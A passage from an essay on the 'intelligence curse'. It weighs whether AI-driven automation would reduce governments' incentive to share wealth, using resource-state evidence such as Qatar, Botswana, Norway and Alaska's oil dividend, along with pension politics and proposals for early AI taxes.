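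This protection might not survive AI, because a ruler would have less to fear from a revolt if machines could do the work of soldiers and police. Living in a very rich country also doesn't guarantee a share of its transfers. In Qatar, about nine in ten residents are foreigners. They have no claim to most of what the state gives its citizens, and the state can deport them.

Democracies with resource wealth have done better. By the mid-1980s, Botswana's government got about half its revenue from diamonds, yet it responded to years of drought with food rations and paid work, and no famine followed. Norway was a democracy with an effective civil service long before it found oil. Researchers still disagree about whether oil generally weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that it did not, while Michael Ross argues that it has since governments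 took control of their oil industries in the 1970s.

Pensioners are also evidence against a simple version of the intelligence curse. They pay little tax on wages, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote. But younger workers also support pensions because they expect to need them. A basic income could attract similar support if nearly everyone depended on it, as long as votes still controlled the government.

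Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should introduce AI taxes before they lose the incentive to. Acting early makes sense, but a later government can repeal a tax or cut a payment. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments.
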